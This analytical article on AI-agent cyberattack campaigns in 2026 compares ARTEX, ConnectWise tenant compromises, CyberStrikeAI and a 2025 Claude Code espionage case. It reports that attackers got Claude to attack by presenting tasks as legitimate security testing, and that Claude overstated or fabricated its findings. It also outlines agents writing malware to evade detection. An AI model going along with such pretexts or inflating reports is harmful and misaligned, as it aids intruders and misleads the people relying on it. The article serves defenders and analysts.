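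The security company Huntress may have seen part of the same activity. On October 13 and 14, somebody sprayed passwords at four law firms from a single internet address, locking two accounts but apparently getting into none, as IntelFusions reported in *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). The same address appeared in the ConnectWise attack a day later. The four law firms may be among Microsoft's eight organizations, so the combined total may be less than 12.

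The attackers targeted eight organizations in this part of the campaign and did not get into any of them with a password. A report that gave only the speed would make this part sound like the most dangerous.

### The ConnectWise route

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly called SkyKick, copies customers' Microsoft 365 data so they can restore anything they lose. Each customer organization has a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft 365 with its own users, mail and files.

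The attack turned the product's normal access against the customers:

1. A customer approves the backup app in its tenant. The app can then read mail, files and the list of users, and it can write data back when it restores something.
2. The app identifies itself to Microsoft with a credential that ConnectWise keeps in its own tenant. No employee of the customer has to log in, so there's no request for a second login factor.
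3. Storm-0940 got hold of that credential and used it to request access to one customer's tenant after another.
4. Where a customer had approved the app, Microsoft's login system could issue a token with the app's permissions, because the request appeared to come from ConnectWise.
5. In some tenants the agents went further. They examined the directory of users, added new credentials to apps, and changed groups and privileged roles.

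The new credentials from the last step can keep working after ConnectWise cancels the stolen one, so a customer that only disconnects the backup app may still have an intruder.

The customers could have done little to prevent the first break-in, because good passwords and up-to-date software would not have blocked a request made with ConnectWise's own credential. In Vapor Panda's best-documented intrusions, by contrast, the agents exploited weaknesses in the victims' own systems.

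Huntress recorded a series of token requests between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on October 15. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity the same day, according to Coker, and found the unauthorized access to its app identities on October 17. It then shut down Cloud Backup and several related services and began restoring them in phases on October 21.

### What the 2,250 tenants are

The number most often attached to this attack is "more than 2,250 tenants". Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach" that many, which could mean that the group tried to get in or that it succeeded. The accounts differ:

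- Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, writes that the group "attempted to access" the tenants and that Microsoft didn't disclose how many it compromised.
- EconoTimes' *Microsoft Ties Storm-0940 to Compromised ConnectWise Application Credentials* (2026) also describes attempted sign-ins and adds that the figure does not represent confirmed breaches.
- The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants, which most readers would take as a count of break-ins.

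"Attempted" is almost certainly right. Burke and Coker both worked from Microsoft's report and describe attempts, and the FBI seems to have had no separate count. The FBI may have meant only that the stolen credential made access possible.

The same sentence in Microsoft's report also links the 2,250 tenants to the 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, so several articles describe the ConnectWise attack as running at that speed. In Kapko's more detailed account, however, 2,900 is the peak number of failures per minute during the earlier password spraying at eight organizations.

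The timing supports Kapko's version. At 2,900 attempts a minute, the attackers could have tried all 2,250 tenants once in 47 seconds, but Huntress saw them move from tenant to tenant a few seconds apart. If they went through the whole list during the 141 minutes Huntress recorded, they tried a new tenant about every four seconds, or 16 a minute. This check is rough because Huntress could see only some of the tenants, but the two rates differ by a factor of about 180.

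Huntress's count is the best evidence of how many intrusions succeeded. By the evening of October 16, Huntress had confirmed unauthorized sign-ins at 162 tenants. About a week later it had found sign-in activity at more than 1,000, and the attempt appeared to have succeeded at more than 300 of them. ConnectWise had shut the services down on October 17, and the later count also covers a second product, Cloud Management, so the increase doesn't mean that the attackers doubled their victims in that week.

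About 30% of sign-ins appeared successful in Huntress's figures. At that rate, the total would be 675 of all 2,250 tenants, though Huntress's customers may not be typical. Jonathan Semon of Huntress told Burke that the app wasn't present in some of the 300, so the true share with access is lower. A successful sign-in also doesn't show that anybody read or copied data. The final number may never be known. Dustin Bolander, who runs a managed service provider, told Burke that some organizations still don't realize they were breached.

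The 30% figure is probably weak evidence about AI agents. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* (2026) describes its data as consistent with scripted tools steered by an operator. That pattern fits Microsoft's account of an AI agent but could also occur without one. A programmer could write a short script that tries one credential on a list of tenants. The agents may have mattered more inside the tenants, where somebody had to work out which permissions to change.

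The sign-ins also all depended on a single credential theft. Counting them as 300 separate successes would greatly overstate Storm-0940's skill at breaking in, while counting only ConnectWise would leave out most of the harm. Microsoft seems to have counted the 2,250 tenants separately, since "hundreds of organizations" would be an odd description of a total that included them.

### South Korean banks and the wider targeting

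The FBI reports that attackers seeking money took personal information on about 67,000 people in the ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. That figure counts people rather than organizations, and the records could have come from one customer database or from several institutions.

This campaign, which CrowdStrike disclosed on October 7, reached data theft, a later stage than most of Vapor Panda's known intrusions reached. But the 67,000 stolen records may well have come from secondary systems rather than a bank's main database, since a large bank has millions of customers.

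At first the campaign appeared limited to one industry in South Korea. Two weeks later, according to Greig, the security company Zscaler reported that ARTEX attacks had hit dozens of industries in several countries. Greig also mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions. If the same attackers were responsible, the South Korean banks were the visible successes of a much broader effort, and a success rate based on them alone would be far too high. If other groups were responsible, Zscaler's findings show that the tool spread and don't change the South Korean figures.

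Successful attacks usually become public before failed attempts, because stolen data attracts attention that failed logins don't. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) relays press reports that attackers allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies. Those cases would be serious, but the reports don't show how many other agencies the attackers targeted.

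By November 25, Microsoft had named six groups that used ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that another of the six, Storm-3358, began attacking financial organizations for money in October. Of these groups, only Storm-0940's targets and failures are reasonably well described.

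### CyberStrikeAI: a slower start, then domain administrator

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described a smaller campaign against educational institutions in several African and Latin American countries. According to Zorz's summary of the findings, the attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing framework. Its language model runs on the attackers' server and sends commands to a simple program on the victim's machine.

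The attackers broke in by hand, through a database server running Microsoft's SQL Server. They spent about a day looking around, then did nothing visible for two weeks. Only after that did they install the agent, which worked as follows:

- Within two minutes, it had set up a way to stay on the machine and gathered basic information about it.
- It then spent about five hours mapping the Windows network.
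- A few days later, it moved to other machines, copied stored passwords from several of them and exported a database, all in less than an hour.

The attackers controlled domain administrator accounts three to four days after they deployed the agent. These accounts can change almost anything on a Windows network.

People did the break-ins in this case, so it provides no evidence of how often agents break in. It does show how quickly agents can work afterward, but the "three to four days" includes long gaps between bursts of activity. The work takes about six hours, so agents running without rest should not need days to finish it. The operator may have been busy or trying to avoid attention. The server restarted mostly during business hours, which also suggests that a person was managing the work.

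Storm-0940's three hours run from picking a target to gaining privileged access in the cloud. Kaspersky's three to four days for CyberStrikeAI start after the break-in and end with control of a Windows network. Because the start and end points differ, the figures don't show that ARTEX is the faster tool.

### The campaign that used Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected an earlier campaign run with an AI agent. Its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got the model to carry out their tasks by presenting them as legitimate security testing.

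The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If "a handful" means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to an attack.

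Anthropic's evidence resembles CrowdStrike's because both companies could examine the attackers' side. Because the model ran on Anthropic's own service, the company could see the instructions and responses for every account it linked to the group, whereas CrowdStrike depended on what a server happened to expose. But Anthropic also ended the campaign by banning the accounts, and some of the 30 organizations might otherwise have been compromised later.

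Anthropic's report is especially relevant to the unconfirmed part of Vapor Panda's count. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down.

That makes it more plausible that some of the unconfirmed intrusions in 2026 didn't happen. But the models are different and a year apart, and Anthropic didn't publish an error rate.

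The reach of these campaigns also appears to have grown since the Claude campaign. Vapor Panda targeted about seven times as many organizations in 11 days as the group behind that campaign is known to have targeted in total.

### A campaign without AI agents

The best candidate for a human-run baseline is a 2021 operation by Nobelium, the Russian state group behind the 2020 attack on customers of the software company SolarWinds. Nobelium targeted resellers and providers of cloud technology to reach their customers, as Tarabay reported in *Russian SolarWinds hackers have a new target* (2021). The ConnectWise attack took the same approach.

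In October 2021, Microsoft said that since May it had notified more than 140 resellers and service providers that Nobelium had targeted them. It believed the group had compromised as many as 14, a success rate of up to 10%. Microsoft also said it had notified 609 customers between July 1 and October 19 of 22,879 Nobelium attacks in total, with a success rate "in the low single digits".

The two rates differ even though they come from one company and describe overlapping activity. The 10% is a share of companies, while the low single digits may be a share of the 22,879 attacks. In that case, a customer attacked 40 times would become a victim if just one attack succeeded. Microsoft's statement about Storm-0940's failures has the same ambiguity.

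Nobelium's campaign was also partly automated. The group relied heavily on password spraying and phishing, and hackers have used scripts to spray passwords for many years. But it had no language model that could choose the next step.

Nobelium targeted 609 customers over 111 days without an AI agent, or more than five a day, compared with about 18 organizations a day for Vapor Panda. That threefold increase is much smaller than the gap between 40 commands an hour and 1,500. But Nobelium was a large, well-funded operation, while CrowdStrike describes a small team behind Vapor Panda, so the increase per person may be much greater.

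The success rates are even harder to compare. Vapor Panda's 70% is seven times Nobelium's 10%, but CrowdStrike examined the attackers' server, where even trivial break-ins leave a record, while Microsoft was looking for compromised customers. The groups also chose different organizations and used different methods. Comparing Nobelium's 10% with Vapor Panda's 4.5% would be worse, because the 10% includes all suspected intrusions and the 4.5% includes only confirmed post-exploitation.

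These campaigns therefore don't show how much AI agents affect the success rate, though the effect may be large.

### Which campaigns can be compared

The table uses each investigator's own units.

| Campaign | Targeted | Entered | Depth reached | Time | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 organizations | About 70%, partly unconfirmed | Post-exploitation confirmed at nine | 11 days | CrowdStrike |
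| Storm-0940, ARTEX campaign | Hundreds of organizations | Unknown; most targeting failed | Lasting privileged access at "many" | Since September; under three hours in some cases | Microsoft, via Greig |
| Storm-0940, password spraying | Eight organizations | None by password | Attempted access | Four days | Microsoft, via Kapko |
| ConnectWise customers, Microsoft's count | More than 2,250 tenants | Undisclosed | New credentials and changed roles in some | Days | Microsoft, via Burke |
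| ConnectWise customers, Huntress's count | More than 1,000 tenants | More than 300 apparent successes, some without access | Varied | Days | Huntress, via Burke |
| South Korean finance | Unknown number of institutions | Unknown number of institutions | Theft of data on about 67,000 people | Reported October 7 | FBI |
| CyberStrikeAI | Educational institutions in several countries | By hand | Domain administrator accounts | Three to four days with the agent | Kaspersky, via Zorz |
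| Claude campaign, 2025 | Roughly 30 organizations | A handful | Data theft in some cases | Detected in mid-September | Anthropic |
| Nobelium, 2021 | More than 140 technology companies | Up to 14 | Compromise | About five months | Microsoft |

Vapor Panda, the Claude campaign and Nobelium's attack on resellers can be roughly compared because the figures for all three count organizations and include some estimate of how many the attackers entered. But the standard of proof differs. Anthropic's handful of intrusions were confirmed, while Microsoft's 14 was an upper estimate and CrowdStrike's 70% included moderate-confidence cases.

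Storm-0940's ARTEX campaign can be compared with Vapor Panda's on reach, and loosely on depth. Both groups used the same tool to target hundreds of organizations within a few weeks, and both gained lasting access to some of them. Their success rates can't be compared because Microsoft says "many" without giving a number.

The two ConnectWise rows are comparable only with each other, because every success in them came from one stolen credential. Huntress's tenants are probably a subset of Microsoft's. The South Korean row has no usable denominator, and the CyberStrikeAI row is useful only for judging how fast an agent works once it is already inside.

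Microsoft may already have the data for a better comparison. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so Microsoft could compare the group's results from before the group adopted ARTEX with those since September.

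## Weigh how analysts read the figures

Most commentary on Vapor Panda's campaign covers how many organizations the agents attacked and how fast they worked, with very little on the success rate. Trent gives the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation and the 70% figure in one short passage but doesn't discuss how the two figures relate. He treats the campaign as the point at which AI-driven intrusion moved "from anecdote to operational scale", which could be true whether the agents entered nine organizations or 140.

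Analysts draw four main conclusions, and only one of them depends on a high success rate.

| Reading | Who holds it | Needs a high success rate? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX expanded the group's reach | CrowdStrike | No | Evidence that Vapor Panda already targeted this many organizations by hand |
| The campaign was highly successful | Kapko, citing CrowdStrike | Yes | Many of the unconfirmed intrusions proving false or trivial |
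| The speed and scale are new, but the techniques are not | Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike; Zorz | No | Agents regularly getting in by methods that people had not used before |
| Less skilled attackers can now run complex operations | FBI; Cisco Talos | No | Only experienced groups getting deep into networks with ARTEX |

The FBI and Cisco Talos base their conclusion on ARTEX attacks in general, so it could be right even if it doesn't apply to Vapor Panda.

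### A small team with more targets

CrowdStrike's analysts write that ARTEX let a small team pursue "a wider target set than manual operations would support", as quoted by The Hacker News. Their claim compares the campaign with a hypothetical one in which the same team did everything by hand. The closest real comparison is Vapor Panda's record since 2021, but the published accounts don't give the number of organizations it targeted in any earlier period.

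CrowdStrike may also have seen more of this campaign than of earlier ones, because the exposed controller contained target lists. Suppose the group attacked 100 organizations by hand in one month of 2024, and CrowdStrike, with data only from victims, found intruders at six. Comparing those six with the more than 200 targets in October would make the new campaign look more than 30 times as large, although the number of targets had only roughly doubled. An old target list from one of the group's servers would show whether something like this happened.

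The reach reading has support from outside CrowdStrike. In its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says tools like ARTEX increase both the number of organizations that attackers target and the variety of routes they try. CISA has responded to such incidents itself, so it didn't need to rely on CrowdStrike. But it gives no figures, and Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had been breached.

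CrowdStrike's other claim, that the group's mission stayed the same, is harder to test. Meyers told Kapko that the mission is "diverse" and tends to focus on sectors and places "that Beijing considers economically or politically important". Almost any ministry, chipmaker or bank fits that description, so the target list can't count against the claim. The attackers' actions after getting in are a better test. If they had copied research from a drug company and left no way back in, it would look like ordinary theft rather than access development. The BLOODALCHEMY backdoor at the nine organizations supports CrowdStrike's view because it gives the attackers a way to return.

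### "Remarkable" success

Kapko's opening sentence, citing CrowdStrike, credits the group with "remarkable speed, scale and success." The claim of success depends on the 70% figure. Meyers's quoted remarks instead stress that "it costs them very little" to run a mass-exploitation campaign, which could be true even if most attempts failed.

The 70% includes an unknown number of unconfirmed cases, but a stronger objection to calling the campaign a success is that the access may not have lasted. Even if every case is real, a group that wants lasting access gains little from a web shell that an administrator deletes the following week. A better measure would be the number of organizations that Vapor Panda could still enter a month later. If it had lost access to 100 of the 140 by the end of November, the campaign's result would have been much more ordinary than its remarkable start. CrowdStrike's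 report may have contributed to such losses by showing defenders what to look for.

The nine cases are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that ARTEX is not very effective, because they are only the confirmed ones. One could still draw that conclusion, since an espionage group gets most of its value from post-exploitation and Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's targeting with the same tool failed. Transcripts in which agents got in, tried to go further and gave up would be much better evidence.

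Even then, nine deep intrusions in 11 days, probably including foreign ministries, would be a good result for a small team.

### Familiar techniques, unfamiliar speed

The most widely supported view is that only the speed and scale are new. Zorz calls the agents' techniques familiar, and Meyers blames the difficulty on "a speed and scale that we're unaccustomed to". CISA says more firmly that these frameworks don't change attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. It also directs readers to an alert from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

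An Italian case complicates this view. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes attacks observed by Italy's national cybersecurity agency that used a different framework, DeepSeek Harness, with a plugin called "Red Team Mode". One agent coordinated five others, which split the work of gathering information, mapping targets, finding flaws, breaking in and staying inside. In some cases the agents wrote malicious code on the spot to get past security tools.

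Human hackers also write custom malware, but it used to take enough work that they saved it for important targets. Many security products recognize malware partly by comparing it with known samples, and code that an agent writes for a single victim has no earlier sample to match. If such code becomes routine, a defense that worked against most attacks will work against fewer of them, even though the list of techniques stays the same.

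*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports Amazon's finding that China-linked groups also used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. Hackers have always stolen passwords, but this use is hard to call familiar, because the groups used the stolen keys to run the models behind further thefts. An attacker who does this avoids even the small token bills that Vapor Panda presumably paid.

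Whether "nothing new" is reassuring depends on the defender's job. An engineer deciding which flaws to fix can use it, because the old lists of common mistakes still apply, but it could mislead a manager deciding whether anyone needs to be on duty overnight. Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, repeated the bureau's warning about three-hour intrusions in a video launching a 90-day awareness campaign. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, notes that the announcement didn't specify how common such intrusions were. But a response plan that allows two days would fail even if only one intrusion in ten were that fast.

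### Do attackers still need skill?

The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Cisco Talos writes that such tools reduce the skill attackers need, and that ARTEX can shorten work that might have taken a skilled team hours or days. Italy's agency reached a similar conclusion about the attacks it saw. If they are right, the lower skill requirement matters more than what Vapor Panda did, because there are far more unskilled people who could use such tools than there are intelligence services.

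The best objection comes from Ian Gray, a vice president at the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint. He told Otto that the frameworks are free, but "what criminals are still figuring out is how to run them". On Russian-language forums, people ask for tutors, offer to work for free to learn, and look for AI models without safety restrictions. People who are still looking for tutors are probably not running complex campaigns yet, though they may well be dangerous next year.

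Otto presents Gray's remarks as consistent with the Italian findings. They are also compatible with the FBI's view, since the FBI describes what the tool makes possible and Gray describes what he sees people managing to do with it. A beginner can probably use ARTEX to break into a neglected server that would have been out of reach a year ago, but repeating Vapor Panda's deepest intrusions would be much harder without its operator's expertise and stolen keys. Gray expects the threshold to fall further if someone starts selling a hosted service that sets up the tool and the model for the buyer, as happened with ransomware.

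If most deep intrusions with these frameworks a year from now still come from groups that could manage without them, skill will have remained the main limit. But investigators can most easily name groups they already track, so published lists of ARTEX users would tend to leave out newcomers even if there were many.

### From 45 attacks to 126

CrowdStrike's count of attacks with AI agents rose from roughly 45 in September to 126 by October 30, which Kapko describes as almost threefold growth from month to month. That is a factor of 2.8, but it is based on only one month's change. At the same rate, CrowdStrike would see about 350 attacks in November, nearly 1,000 in December and about 29 million in October 2027, so the rate can't last for long.

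It's unclear what counts as an "attack", and the total might include attempts that security software blocked. If it includes every organization where CrowdStrike reported post-exploitation, password spraying or credential scanning by Vapor Panda, that group alone accounts for at least 21 of the 81 additional attacks.

An analyst also has to recognize that an AI agent was behind an attack before including it in this count, and in September analysts had less idea what to look for. CrowdStrike published its first report on ARTEX on October 7. It then got transcripts and file names from the exposed controller that it could use to recognize other attacks.

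Suppose there were 100 such attacks in September, of which CrowdStrike recognized 45%, and 140 in October, of which it recognized 90%. Its count would have risen 180%, from 45 to 126, while attacks rose only 40%. This problem would be smaller if analysts rechecked September's data for the new signs, but Kapko doesn't report whether they did.

CrowdStrike was also expanding its monitoring. On October 30, it announced that its OverWatch team would hunt for threats across AI systems and Google's cloud. The expansion probably came too late to affect the October figure much, but it could raise the counts for November and after.

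Some of the increase is almost certainly real, because several companies with different customers are unlikely to report the same trend by mistake. On October 30, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reported recent intrusions with tools like ARTEX. The group's November update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Arghire's *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (2026) reported that more Chinese groups were adopting ARTEX and that attackers had used it against Barracuda, a security company.

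Their reports are better evidence that attacks rose than of how much they rose. The growing number of exposed ARTEX consoles doesn't show how large the increase was either. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the count of 8,427 covers everything that crawlers found between June 1 and November 24. A console switched off in October is still in the total, so the total isn't comparable with a count of consoles online in early November.

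Governments were also just starting to identify these attacks. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed its first cases involving an AI agent only in late November, Otto reports. Earlier Swiss cases may have gone unrecognized. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of a possible "avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become available at bargain prices. Her forecast is conditional and doesn't help estimate how many attacks there were in October.

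### What security vendors stand to gain

CrowdStrike makes money when organizations worry about intruders. The day after it published the Vapor Panda report, it announced its expanded threat hunting and promoted Agent Graph, a product that shows what AI agents do on a computer.

None of this makes the figures wrong. The companies with the best evidence about hacking mostly sell protection from it, and their evidence comes from the software they sell. If CrowdStrike invented a breach of a foreign ministry, the ministry or a rival company might contradict it. CrowdStrike also doesn't always choose the alarming interpretation. In an October 23 post, it argued that practical obstacles would probably prevent immediate widespread use of PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language PHP.

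Commercial interest is more likely to influence which true things a company emphasizes. A company may, for example, give a journalist a percentage without the breakdown that would make it less striking. Commercial interest can also encourage reassurance. Meyers told Kapko that the problem isn't hopeless and that organizations need to be able to see what happens on their computers and accounts. That is reasonable advice, and CrowdStrike sells products for doing it. A vendor benefits more from saying both that the threat is severe and that existing products can handle it than from saying only one of these.

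It makes sense to look for corroboration, preferably from sources with different incentives. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco all support the general picture of faster attacks on more targets. They also sell security products, but they compete with CrowdStrike and so have some reason to point out its mistakes. CISA's experience with incidents is better corroboration. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 5, 2026) draws on the bureau's investigations and on reports from victims. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general.) Government agencies have reasons to want public attention too, but they don't sell security products.

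This support covers the tool, its speed and its wide use, but not the nine organizations with confirmed post-exploitation or the 70% figure. Only CrowdStrike has counted those. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no number of incidents, so it can't be used to check the success rate.

### Whether a targeted organization should search for intruders

An organization that learns it was on Vapor Panda's target list doesn't know whether the agents got in, or even whether they tried. If a thorough search by outside specialists costs $50,000 and the chance of an intrusion is 70%, the search is worth paying for when finding the intruder would save more than about $71,000. If the chance is 4.5%, finding the intruder would have to save more than $1.1 million. Both thresholds double if the search finds only half of all intruders.

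A foreign ministry or chipmaker would easily clear even the higher threshold, so it should search for a compromise regardless of which figure it believes. A small think tank might reasonably hesitate at 4.5%. It could start by spending a few hours checking its own logs, and pay for specialists only if it found something suspicious. Believing that the campaign was highly successful therefore matters most for organizations with little money or little to lose, and it also makes the search more urgent.

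The other readings affect what the search should cover:

- If the main change is reach, an organization can't assume that it is too obscure to interest a foreign intelligence service. It should also repeat the search, because an operator with too many targets may come back to a forgotten web shell months later.
- If speed is the main change, a quiet network in December proves little, since the noisy part may have lasted one night in October. The search has to use old logs. CISA advises keeping logs on a separate system where intruders can't tamper with them, and looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.
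- If less skilled attackers can now use the same tool, the organization should look for more than Vapor Panda's own malware, because other people may have found the same open door.

Trent lists several signs to look for: commands that contain "artx" or "artex", cloud roles that begin with "artx-", and a program called GameHook under the name svchost.exe, which normally belongs to a Windows component. In the December notice, the FBI adds accounts that appear within seconds, and the word "artex" in user agents, the labels that programs send to websites to identify themselves. Attackers can easily change these names, and some already use labels like "authorized" or "security-scan" to look harmless, so finding none of the listed names doesn't rule out an intrusion.

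A match with an internet address in the FBI's notice doesn't prove an attack. The notice lists many addresses that attackers have used, but the bureau tells organizations to investigate them before blocking any, because hosting companies reassign addresses and a harmless service may now have one. The behavior of the attackers' agents is harder to disguise. According to the FBI, they decide quickly, change a failed request and resend it almost at once, and use new passwords as soon as they find them.

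Otto writes that the FBI's Leatherman asks victims who suspect an intrusion to contact a local field office or the bureau's online complaint center, because an early report lets the FBI warn others. An organization on an active attacker's list arguably has enough reason to start looking for an intrusion, and any sign of access is enough to report. CISA recommends practicing, before an incident, how to save disk images and memory. An administrator who simply deletes a web shell may destroy the evidence of what the attacker did next.

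For attacks still in progress, the FBI wants core containment to run automatically. Software would revoke a stolen credential or disconnect an infected machine, and people would review the decision afterward. This will sometimes cut off a legitimate employee. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how common the three-hour intrusions are, but waiting for approval could easily take longer than the attack.

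A search can also miss an intruder who uses valid credentials or, as in the Greek case, a forged token that the server accepts. An organization on the target list should therefore replace its keys and passwords even if the search finds nothing.
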